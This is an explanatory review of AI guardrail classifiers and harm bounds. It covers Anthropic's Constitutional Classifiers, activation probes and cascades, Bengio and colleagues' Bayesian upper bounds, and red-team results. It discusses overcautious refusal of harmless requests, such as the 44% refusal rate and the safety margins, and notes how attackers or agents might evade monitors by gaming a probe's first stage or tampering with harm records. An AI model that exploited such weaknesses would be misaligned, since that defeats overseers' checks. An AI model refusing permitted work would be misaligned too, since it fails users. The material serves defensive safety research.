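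Using the running maximum changes what the classifier learns. If the answer in the example is harmless, the four penalties add up to about 2.5 with the current scores and 3.9 with the running maximum, so a single false spike is penalized more. This is appropriate because one spike is enough to cut off a good answer. If the answer is harmful, the total falls from about 7.3 to 6.5 because the classifier doesn't have to keep its score high after correctly flagging the answer. The system cannot take back text that the user has already read, so the loss penalizes low scores early in a harmful answer as well as late ones.

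The running maximum made training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore phased it in:

p = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

They started with ω = 0 and raised it steadily until it reached 1 three quarters of the way through training.

The output classifier can still block an answer too late, after harmful text has already appeared. Sharma and colleagues measured how often this happens using 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. When the classifier blocked an answer, they cut the text at the point where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model then compared the text before the cut with an unrestricted answer, and judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

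The two classifiers together added 23.7% to the compute cost of running the guarded model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's prices and 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Input was so much longer presumably because requests often include long conversations or attached documents. It made up about 97% of the tokens the classifiers read, so any large saving had to come from reducing the cost of processing input.

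### One classifier for the whole exchange

In 2025, neither classifier received both the request and the answer, and red teamers found ways to exploit that. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as they appear, using the request as context. The existing input classifier worked well when it also received the answer, so the change needed no new kind of training. Red teamers found fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per query as with the older pair.

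But the new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair, since a larger model now read the answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 object detector by Paul Viola and Michael Jones, in which a simple check quickly rejected most negative examples.

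A false alarm from the cheap classifier costs some compute but does not bother the user, so its threshold can be low. Anthropic compares this to a clerk who refers a doubtful case to a manager instead of turning the customer away. The cost of a cascade follows a simple formula from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*:

total cost = cost of first stage + share of traffic passed on × cost of second stage

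In the first cascade Anthropic tested, the first classifier was about a third as large as the second and sent it about 10% of the traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that, matching the share the researchers report. To save much more, they needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

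### A probe inside the guarded model

A linear probe uses calculations that the guarded model performs anyway. To choose each token, a language model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a logit. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

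A calculation this simple can work only if the activations represent harm in a simple way, and *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) provides evidence that they do. In 12 models from four families, a weighted sum of activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and 100 labelled examples of each kind were enough to find the weights.

Anthropic's probe reads the activations of every layer because it performed worse when layers were left out. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on about a quarter of the earlier classifiers' training examples, using scores from a larger Constitutional Classifier as labels.

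One was to average the logits over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd token would not trigger an alarm. In use, the system instead keeps a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

The other change concerned openings. Suppose two answers in the training data begin with the same harmless paragraph, and then one goes on to give forbidden instructions while the other does not. An ordinary loss pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues used a weighted loss to avoid this:

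loss = Σ w_t × L_BCE(y, σ(z_t)), where w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_s/τ)

In this formula, z_t is the averaged logit at token t, and σ turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The sum in the denominator runs over all the scored tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. If the logit is −4 during the opening and 3 once the instructions begin, a token in the opening counts about a thousandth as much as a later one, so giving the opening a low score adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless answer, the same weights make a confident false alarm add a lot to the loss. A probe trained with this loss let fewer jailbreaks through than one trained with the running maximum, both with and without the gradual phase-in.

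The weighted loss also moves the score further from a probability. If half of the training answers with a certain opening turn out harmful, the calibrated probability of a harmful ending is 0.5. ProbGuard, described in the previous section, is meant to predict that number. The weighted loss gives up this calibration so that Anthropic's probe interrupts fewer good answers. A low score early in an answer means that the probe has found little sign of harm so far, and it is not a forecast of how the answer will end.

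### From two logits to a verdict

In the production system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the text of the request and the answer. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The first section's question about purifying a chemical can serve as an example, with invented thresholds and logits. Suppose the probe escalates anything with a score above 0.2 and the system blocks anything with a final score above 0.6. The answer opens with general remarks about solubility, and the probe's logit is −3, which gives a score of 0.05, too low to escalate. When the answer turns to a specific procedure, the logit rises to 1 and the score to 0.73. The system then calls the external classifier, whereas a system with only the probe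 and the 0.6 threshold would stop the answer here.

The external classifier recognizes an ordinary laboratory method and gives a logit of −1.5. The final logit is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−1.5) = −0.125, or a score of 0.47, so the answer continues. If the chemical were on the restricted list, the classifier might give a logit of 2. The final logit would then be 0.55 + 0.90 = 1.45, or a score of 0.81, and the system would block the rest of the answer.

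A user whose request is blocked may still get a response from another model. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology, according to Anthropic. Fable 5's protections against hacking also run a probe first and then a classifier, SC Media reported in June 2026.

The final score is not a probability either, even if both logits come from calibrated probabilities. Suppose harmful and harmless exchanges are equally common, and the probe and the classifier each give odds of 3 to 1 that an exchange is harmful. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A weighted average leaves the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%, which would be right only if one added no evidence beyond the other's. The system can still rank exchanges well, and adjusting the threshold can compensate for scores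 that are consistently too close to 0.5.

### Do the probe and the classifier make different mistakes?

Combining two classifiers helps most when they fail on different exchanges. To test for this, Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked about 7,000 past exchanges in which red teamers had tried to get forbidden information. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers. The researchers conclude that the probe and the external classifier err more independently, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. A plausible reason is that the external classifiers are both language models reading the same text, while the probe uses the guarded model's activations.

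A correlation between rankings is indirect evidence about errors, since two classifiers can disagree about the order of exchanges that both would block. The more direct evidence is that the probe and one external classifier together let fewer jailbreaks through than two external classifiers did, and used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the test, which would make the result look somewhat better than it should. But equal weights did nearly as well for the pair with the probe, so tuning the weights probably explains little of the gain.

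In a cascade, though, the classifiers' different mistakes help only with the probe's false alarms. The external classifier never sees an exchange that the probe scores as harmless, so it cannot correct the probe's misses. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 forerunner, sometimes found a cascade slightly better than its second-stage classifier alone. Its authors think this is because the first stage screened out many exchanges that would have become false alarms. They warn that the gain may disappear if attackers learn to get a low score from the first stage.

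Researchers disagree about how easily attackers could fool a probe. Anthropic argues that this is harder than fooling a model's final output, because an attacker has less control over the activations. The 2025 forerunner suggests that probes might be more vulnerable to direct attack, partly because they depend on the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. The 7,000 exchanges cannot settle this because they are a fixed set, so nobody could adapt an attack to the probe. Red teamers later spent about 1,700 hours attacking the complete system and found one serious jailbreak. This is evidence that the combination works, but it does not show how much of the protection comes from the probe.

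The savings are clearer. In December 2025, Anthropic tested the complete system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compared the compute cost of four designs, taking their own version of the older pair of classifiers as 100:

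| Design | Relative compute cost |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 |
| Probe followed by an external classifier | 3.5 |

The last design uses about one fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Some of the saving comes from newer models and more efficient software, which had already cut the exchange classifier's compute to about a third by the time of the first cascade. The complete system would add roughly 1% to the compute used to serve Claude Opus 4 traffic.

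### Setting the thresholds

The 2025 system used one threshold for requests and another for answers. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts in a test collection while staying within three limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the system could wrongly block at most 5% of single requests and add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate in longer conversations. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that tend to look harmful, it could add at most 5 percentage points to the refusal rate.

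For the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues instead used the fixed refusal rate mentioned in the first section, 0.1% of WildChat conversations. With 100,000 conversations, for example, a developer would score and rank them all, then place the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. This method doesn't require any attack data. For the lightweight stage of the first cascade, by contrast, the researchers set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming, and accepted however much harmless traffic was flagged with them.

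The caps and the fixed rate are both ways to tune a classifier's threshold. They control how often it refuses, but only approximately in real use. The exchange classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but it refused 0.038% of Anthropic's real traffic. Threshold tuning does not give the probability that an exchange is harmful if the classifier lets it through.

That probability depends on how many harmful exchanges the classifier misses. It can miss a large share even when it has a low false-alarm rate and looks good overall. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* gives the example of a deployed classifier with 9 billion parameters. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, it would score the harmful one higher 94% of the time. But with a threshold that limited false alarms to 1%, it caught only 30% of the harmful requests.

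Suppose two classifiers each refuse 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. If the first catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and the second catches only 30%, about one in 100,000 of the exchanges the first passes will be harmful, compared with about one in 14,000 for the second. The deployer would see practically the same refusal rate from both. If attackers found a new jailbreak that one of the classifiers always missed, that classifier's refusal rate on ordinary traffic would not change.

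Sharma and colleagues tested many thresholds on a collection of attacks, which gives an estimate of how many attacks the classifier misses. But the estimate applies to attacks like those in the collection, in the same proportions. Someone who tries 50 variations of a request and keeps the one that works will succeed more often than the average attempt in the collection.

Anthropic can also respond to uncertainty about misses by blocking more requests. In 2026, it described a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request about cybersecurity has to look very clearly safe to get through. A larger margin should reduce misses but increase false alarms, and Anthropic does not attach a probability of harm to any margin size.

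## How is an upper bound on the probability of harm derived?

Bengio and colleagues want to calculate a safety margin from the evidence rather than set it by judgment. Their 2024 paper is about an AI agent that proposes actions and a guardrail that can reject them. Answering a request is also an action, so the mathematics applies to chatbots too.

Earlier that year, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio had written that he most wanted to prevent confidently wrong predictions about the harm an action could do. A system can make this error by relying on one explanation of its data when another that fits almost as well predicts disaster. The method in the 2024 paper therefore considers many explanations and gives special weight to those that predict harm.

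### Theories and the committee

Each theory, or candidate description of the world, gives a probability of harm in every context. The context is whatever the guardrail is judging, such as a request together with a proposed answer. A theory starts with a prior, which is its probability before any evidence comes in. Bayes' theorem then gives its posterior:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P_τ(D) / (sum of P(τ′) × P_τ′(D) over all theories τ′)

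In this formula, τ is a theory, D is the data so far, P(τ) is the theory's prior probability, and P_τ(D) is the probability of the data under the theory. The data raises a theory's probability relative to other theories if the data was more probable under that theory than under the others.

In the earlier example of a request about purifying a chemical, suppose "harm" means that the answer gives real help to somebody planning to poison people. Suppose also that there are only three theories about requests like this one (the numbers are invented). Under theory A, which has a prior of 0.6, nearly all of them come from laboratories. Under theory B, with a prior of 0.3, a few come from would-be poisoners. Under theory C, with a prior of 0.1, most come from a group collecting instructions piece by piece.

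The service's records turn out to be 15 times as probable under A as under C, and three times as probable under B as under C. Multiplying each prior by its factor gives 9, 0.9 and 0.1, and dividing by the total of 10 gives the posteriors:

| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
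| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The last column adds up to 0.0144, so the average probability of harm, weighted by how plausible each theory is, is about 1.4%.

Bengio and colleagues use a committee of wise people to explain the alternative to averaging. The members' theories all fit the data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions is like taking a vote, and the member who is right may be outnumbered. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability cannot be higher, because the correct member's figure is among those considered.

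Real theories are not equally plausible, though, and a large enough set of them will include one that predicts every action is deadly. The method therefore has to exclude implausible theories but keep the true one.

### The bound for independent data

The simplest case is one where every observation is an independent draw from the same unchanging source. If the true theory, written τ*, is on a list of distinct theories and has a prior above zero, its posterior approaches 1 as the data accumulates. Proposition 3.3 in the paper builds on this. With probability 1, there is some number N such that after N or more observations

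P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)

where H = 1 means that harm occurs, x is the context, and τ̃ is the theory with the highest value of P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D).

Each theory's posterior is multiplied by its probability of harm, and the upper bound is the probability of harm under the theory with the highest product. Once there is enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's product is at least as high as the true theory's, and its posterior is no higher, so its probability of harm must be at least as high as the true one.

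In the example, C has the highest product, so the bound is 90%. But nobody knows N, so a deployer can't tell whether a thousand observations are enough or a billion are needed. The proposition therefore gives no confidence level for a bound calculated today. Real requests also aren't independent draws from a fixed source, because traffic changes and users react to earlier answers.

### The bound for any data

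Propositions 4.3 and 4.5 do not assume independence, and their bounds hold at a given confidence level. Both depend on the fact that, for any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

To see why, suppose C is true and consider 1 divided by its posterior, which starts at 1/0.1 = 10. This number cannot rise on average. A rival's posterior rises relative to C's only after observations that are more probable under the rival, and since C is true, those observations are too infrequent to raise the ratio on average. If C's posterior fell to 0.005, the number would reach 200. A positive number that starts at 10 and never rises on average has at most a 10/200, or 5%, chance of ever reaching 200. Bengio and colleagues compare this number to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had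 more than a one-in-20 chance of multiplying by 20, buyers could expect to profit.

Proposition 4.3 follows almost directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and in every context,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ (highest value of P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)) / (δ × P(τ*))

This bound is the highest product in the table divided by the lowest posterior that the true theory is likely to reach. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1 for the true theory, that posterior is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the bound is 0.009 / 0.005 = 1.8, or 180%. The bound is correct but useless, because no probability exceeds 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the division can have this effect.

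Proposition 4.5 is stronger because it discards implausible theories. The deployer chooses a cutoff, α, and ranks the theories by posterior. A theory stays in the plausible set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and in every context,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) among the theories in the plausible set

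The condition on α keeps the true theory in the set of plausible theories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. The combined posterior in the test is never more than 1, so when this holds, the true theory always passes. The true probability of harm is then no higher than the highest probability given by any theory in the set.

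### Why a calibrated average is not a bound

With α = 0.05, theory B is kept because its posterior of 0.09 is above the required 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, while theory C is dropped because its posterior is only 0.01 and it needs 0.05. The bound is then 5%, the probability of harm under B. But if C is true, the real probability of harm is 90%. Because C has a prior of 0.1, the condition on α would then require δ to be above 0.5, and the guarantee would hold with probability below one half.

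With α = 0.004 and δ = 0.05, the condition holds, since 0.004 is less than 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. C stays in the plausible set, and the bound is 90% with 95% confidence. A small change in the required confidence can change the bound greatly. A deployer who accepts 88% confidence could set α at 0.011, which excludes C and gives a bound of 5%. At 90% confidence or more, C has to stay, and the bound is 90%.

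The average of 1.4% is far below the 95% bound, yet it can be perfectly calibrated. If there were many services in this position, with A true for 90% of them, B for 9% and C for 1%, then 1.44% of all their answers would do harm, as predicted. But at a service where C is true, the figure is too low by a factor of about 60 for every such request. If each service answers a thousand of these requests, the average number of harmful answers is about 14, but most services would have about one, some about 50, and a few about 900.

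A calibration test that pools all the services would show no error, but attackers have every reason to look for the cases where the average is too low. The average also depends on the priors being about right, whereas the 95% bound requires only that the true theory have a prior above 0.08 (0.004 divided by 0.05).

Developers often restrain agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, by penalizing them for straying too far from a model of trusted behavior. Cohen et al. (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, found a related weakness in this method. They proved that if the model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent. Systems at the time were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model suggested that the problem could matter in practice. They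 proposed changing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which likewise replaces a best estimate with a more cautious standard.

This caution can lead a deployer to refuse harmless requests. In the example, the evidence favors theory A, under which only one answer in a thousand does harm, so a deployer who refuses everything with a bound above 5% would probably be turning away laboratory staff for no reason. More evidence can lower the bound. Ten further observations, each twice as probable under A as under C, would cut C's posterior roughly a thousandfold, enough to exclude C even at α = 0.004. If B were still included, the bound would fall to 5% with no loss of confidence. But evidence can only separate theories that predict different observations. If two theories make the same predictions about everything the service records but different predictions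 about harm, no amount of data will exclude the one that predicts more harm.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried the bounds on a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. Their bandit had 10 arms, each with 10 yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features added to the average reward. The agent started by treating all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. Rewards also varied randomly, so the agent could only learn the list gradually.

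If a reward exceeded a certain threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The arms that paid best were therefore the most dangerous, which was meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes to compare four guardrails. Each one rejected an arm if its estimate of the chance of an explosion was above a set limit:

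- The Proposition 3.3 guardrail used the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm.
- The Proposition 4.5 guardrail used the worst theory in the plausible set.
- The posterior predictive guardrail used the average over all theories.
- The "cheating" guardrail used the true probability, which no real guardrail would know.

Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent died often when the limit was 10%, since an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has about a 93% chance of dying. With a low enough limit, it almost never died. With the averaging guardrail, the agent also avoided dying at low limits, but at higher ones it died often and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

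Results for the Proposition 4.5 guardrail depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms, and the agent earned more but died often. With the limit at 10%, deaths eventually came so early that they reduced the reward as well. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the averaging guardrail. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low α, although its proof did not apply because the data was not independent.

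So the experiment gives no reason to prefer the worst plausible theory to the average. But the test strongly favored averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. This guaranteed that the average was calibrated, and a real guardrail would have no such guarantee.

The settings with a strong guarantee were also the least practical, because the guardrail rejected nearly everything at the low end of the α range. Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so Proposition 4.5 gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005.

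In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random with no guardrail and no deaths. At larger values of α, the estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, the estimate was usually too low for arms with a 50% chance of exploding. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an overestimate matters least.

### Does the true theory have a high enough prior?

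The bandit's true theory was certain to be among the 1,024 candidates, but in the real world the true theory may be missing. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen then with a coin example, given here with specific probabilities in place of their general ones. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only theories with a prior above zero are that it lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the two theories by nine. The posterior never settles, and it comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory over and over.

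In this example, "harm" means that the next toss lands heads. When tails first leads by three tosses, the odds against the mostly-heads theory are 729 to 1, so with α = 0.004 that theory drops out of the plausible set. The upper bound on the probability of harm is then 10%, although the true probability is 50%.

If the true theory is not among those considered and the data is independent, the posterior generally concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. That may be good enough for forecasting, but it is less reassuring for safety because a theory can predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

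A prior above zero satisfies the theorem but may not give a useful bound. A common prior favors simple theories by halving the probability for each extra bit needed to describe them. A true theory that takes 100 bits to describe would then have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, so α would have to be even smaller, and the plausible set could include some very strange theories. Data will eventually rule out most of them if they make different predictions. But Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories might fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Limiting this overcaution is one of the six open problems they list. They suggest a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior for the agent to learn from.

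### Can anyone specify harm and compute the posterior?

Nobody has to write a formula for harm, because different theories can include different interpretations of the word. Bengio and colleagues say it is another open problem to turn a description in ordinary language into an event with a probability, since labeling enough examples by hand would be impractical.

Records of harm also have to be reliable. Suppose H = 1 means that harm occurred in one theory and that somebody recorded harm in another. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data, so the evidence doesn't favor either one. If the records become inaccurate, the evidence will favor the theory about records, even though it is wrong. An agent could exploit this by tampering with the records. Bengio and colleagues reply that with a small enough α, both theories will probably still be in the plausible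 set before the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then try to block the first attempt.

Computing the posterior was easy for 1,024 theories, but a theory of everything that could follow from a chatbot's answer would be too large to write down, and there would be far too many such theories to check. Bengio and colleagues mainly suggest training a neural network to estimate posteriors, so that most of the computation happens before a request arrives. The guardrail would also have to search for the worst plausible theory while the user waits, and finding the set of plausible theories is harder than estimating the posterior alone. Bengio and colleagues hope that partial theories might be enough, much as people imagine specific ways a plan could go wrong without modeling the whole world.

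Bengio argues that the estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, without needing unlimited data, so more powerful hardware could make this kind of system safer.

Until then, the estimates will contain errors, and even small ones can change the bound greatly. Suppose a neural network gives theory C a posterior of 0.003 instead of the correct 0.01. The error is less than one percentage point, but with α = 0.004 it removes C from the plausible set and lowers the bound from 90% to 5%. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes exact posteriors. An agent that learned where the network makes such errors could choose actions for which the bound is too low. How to correct for these errors conservatively is still an open problem.

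### LawZero's safety case

Bengio co-leads LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build an approximate Bayesian predictor called the Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) introduces a safety case for it, a structured argument that the system would be safe under stated conditions. Bengio and colleagues give the full argument in their 2026 paper.

The predictor would learn from much the same text as present language models, but in a different form. Most statements would be labeled as claims that somebody made, and only statements such as measurements and proofs would count as facts. If somebody writes that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to assign probabilities to the possible explanations for why they wrote it, including that the Earth is flat. Users could then ask how likely a statement is to be true, rather than what a person would say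 about it.

Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It is meant to keep the predictor from learning to steer events, for instance by making people easier to predict. A separate guardrail would use the predictor's estimates of harm to withhold risky answers.

The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the training process rather than any single request. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harmful event by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. The theorem states:

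probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The paper sorts randomly initialized predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the true posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most their product, one in a million.

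The proof takes only a few lines once C_bad exists, so the argument depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues show why they might be small using the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical messages for each user. If 1% of predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

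Assuming independence is very generous, because a predictor that had failed to learn about one form of manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence, and that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training score. They also acknowledge that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. Red teamers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

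The paper offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the true posterior. So if a guardrail using the true posterior would be safe over the whole period of use, the real guardrail is also safe in the limit. This argument gives no assurance about a predictor at any particular stage of training.

Neither argument gives a harm bound for a single request. The 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's average over theories, so even a perfect predictor would give the chemistry request 1.4%, not 90%. Averaging adds some caution, since theory C makes the figure about 14 times higher than it would be under A alone. A deployer could also set a stricter limit to allow for errors. But unlike the 2024 method, the guardrail does not look for the worst plausible theory. The safety case also leaves out deliberate misuse, adversarial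 requests, and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Misuse and adversarial requests are the main reasons companies use guardrail classifiers.

### Criticism and replies

One of the most serious objections is that obtaining the Bayesian predictor is the hard part. A co-author of the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues expected readers to raise this when he introduced the work on a forum for AI safety researchers, and he agreed that it was probably true. He described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

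He also agreed that the predictor might require a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has actually learned about the world. A model trained on human text may represent the truth internally but still answer as a person would. The 2026 paper argues that separating claims from facts lets people ask about the facts directly, and that the predictor has to reason through statements in ordinary language that people can inspect. The paper acknowledges that this is only a partial solution, because the neural network could contain knowledge that it never expresses in words. This response makes the plan more concrete, but testing it requires a working predictor.

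A guardrail also has to predict what an action would cause. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that a system can't learn causes from data without also acting or making causal assumptions. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that a system built this way would only index human knowledge. That might often be enough for a guardrail, since many dangers are already well understood, but it would help less with new kinds of harm.

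In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the system could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. This partly answers the objection, because records of experiments contain information about causes.

Bengio also conceded in the interview that no guardrail will be perfect and that a fully adversarial agent will always find a way past it. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent does not learn to exploit the guardrail's errors, and rejecting actions when the guardrail's estimate is uncertain. This could work for an agent that LawZero trains itself, but it would not stop a human attacker and would be harder to apply to another company's model.

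No publicly known product runs a guardrail based on the 2024 bound or on LawZero's predictor. Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers do not compute posteriors over theories, so the theorem does not apply to their scores. In late November 2026, LawZero still described guardrails for AI agents as something it expected the Scientist AI to provide. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an early version would probably not meet the theorem's conditions, and that fine-tuning an existing model instead of training one from scratch would lose the guarantees. He would still like companies to add such a version to their existing monitors, because he thinks it would reduce the risk and allow time to build the full system.

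## How often have these classifiers failed in tests and in use?

The evidence for the guardrail classifiers that companies use today comes from tests rather than a theorem. Anthropic's test results are among the most detailed, because it has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers and published how far the attackers got.

### The 2025 prototype

For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues recruited red teamers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and encountered the classifiers at least three times. The participants included academics, experienced red teamers and newcomers. All received the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a description of how the safeguards worked.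 They tried to find one jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer every question. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered.

To judge the red teamers' answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question and turned the key information in its answers into a checklist. A language model then compared each red teamer's answers with the checklist. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from the model without safeguards.

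The red teamers spent about 4,700 hours on the task, an estimate based on usage logs and the participants' own accounts, which may be exaggerated. The paper's better-known figure of "over 3,000" hours is the cautious end of that estimate. They submitted 113 reports, of which nine got answers to more than six of the ten questions and none got answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report got answers to more than five questions, and the most successful red teamer got answers to six across all their reports.

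The questions varied greatly in difficulty. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest one, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. If all ten questions had been as easy as that one, somebody might well have found a universal jailbreak, but a set as hard as the hardest question would have made the classifiers look almost impenetrable.

The checklist was also an imperfect measure of danger. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers would have helped an attacker much less than an unrestricted answer, because the grader had trouble telling general knowledge from usable instructions. The payment rules may have biased the result in the other direction, because red teamers earned their reward at half the unrestricted level of detail and so had little reason to look for anything more powerful.

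Sharma and colleagues used the best red teamer's result, six out of ten, to estimate how the classifiers would affect a real weapons project with many steps. In their model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If partial information were never enough, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance of completing twenty would be about one in 27,000. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a jailbreak that works on one step is more likely to work on the next, and an attacker who gets stuck can try again. The researchers present the model as an illustration rather than a precise estimate.

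The prototype was too strict to release. The researchers had put robustness first, and it refused about 44% of the traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses nearly half of all traffic stops many attacks just by being strict, so the red teamers' failure was a poor guide to how a usable version would perform.

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts against different versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure was probably so low because many red teamers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the safeguards. A later version let even less through on the same prompts, and it refused only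 about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. But those prompts were written for the prototype, so nobody in this test had tried to defeat the later version.

### From prototype to public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues also trained a version that covered only chemical weapons, and the figures people usually quote for the 2025 system come from tests of this version. They tested it on automatically generated attacks (10,000, according to Anthropic), some designed specifically to defeat classifiers. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its safety training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. No single type of attack got answers to all ten test questions.

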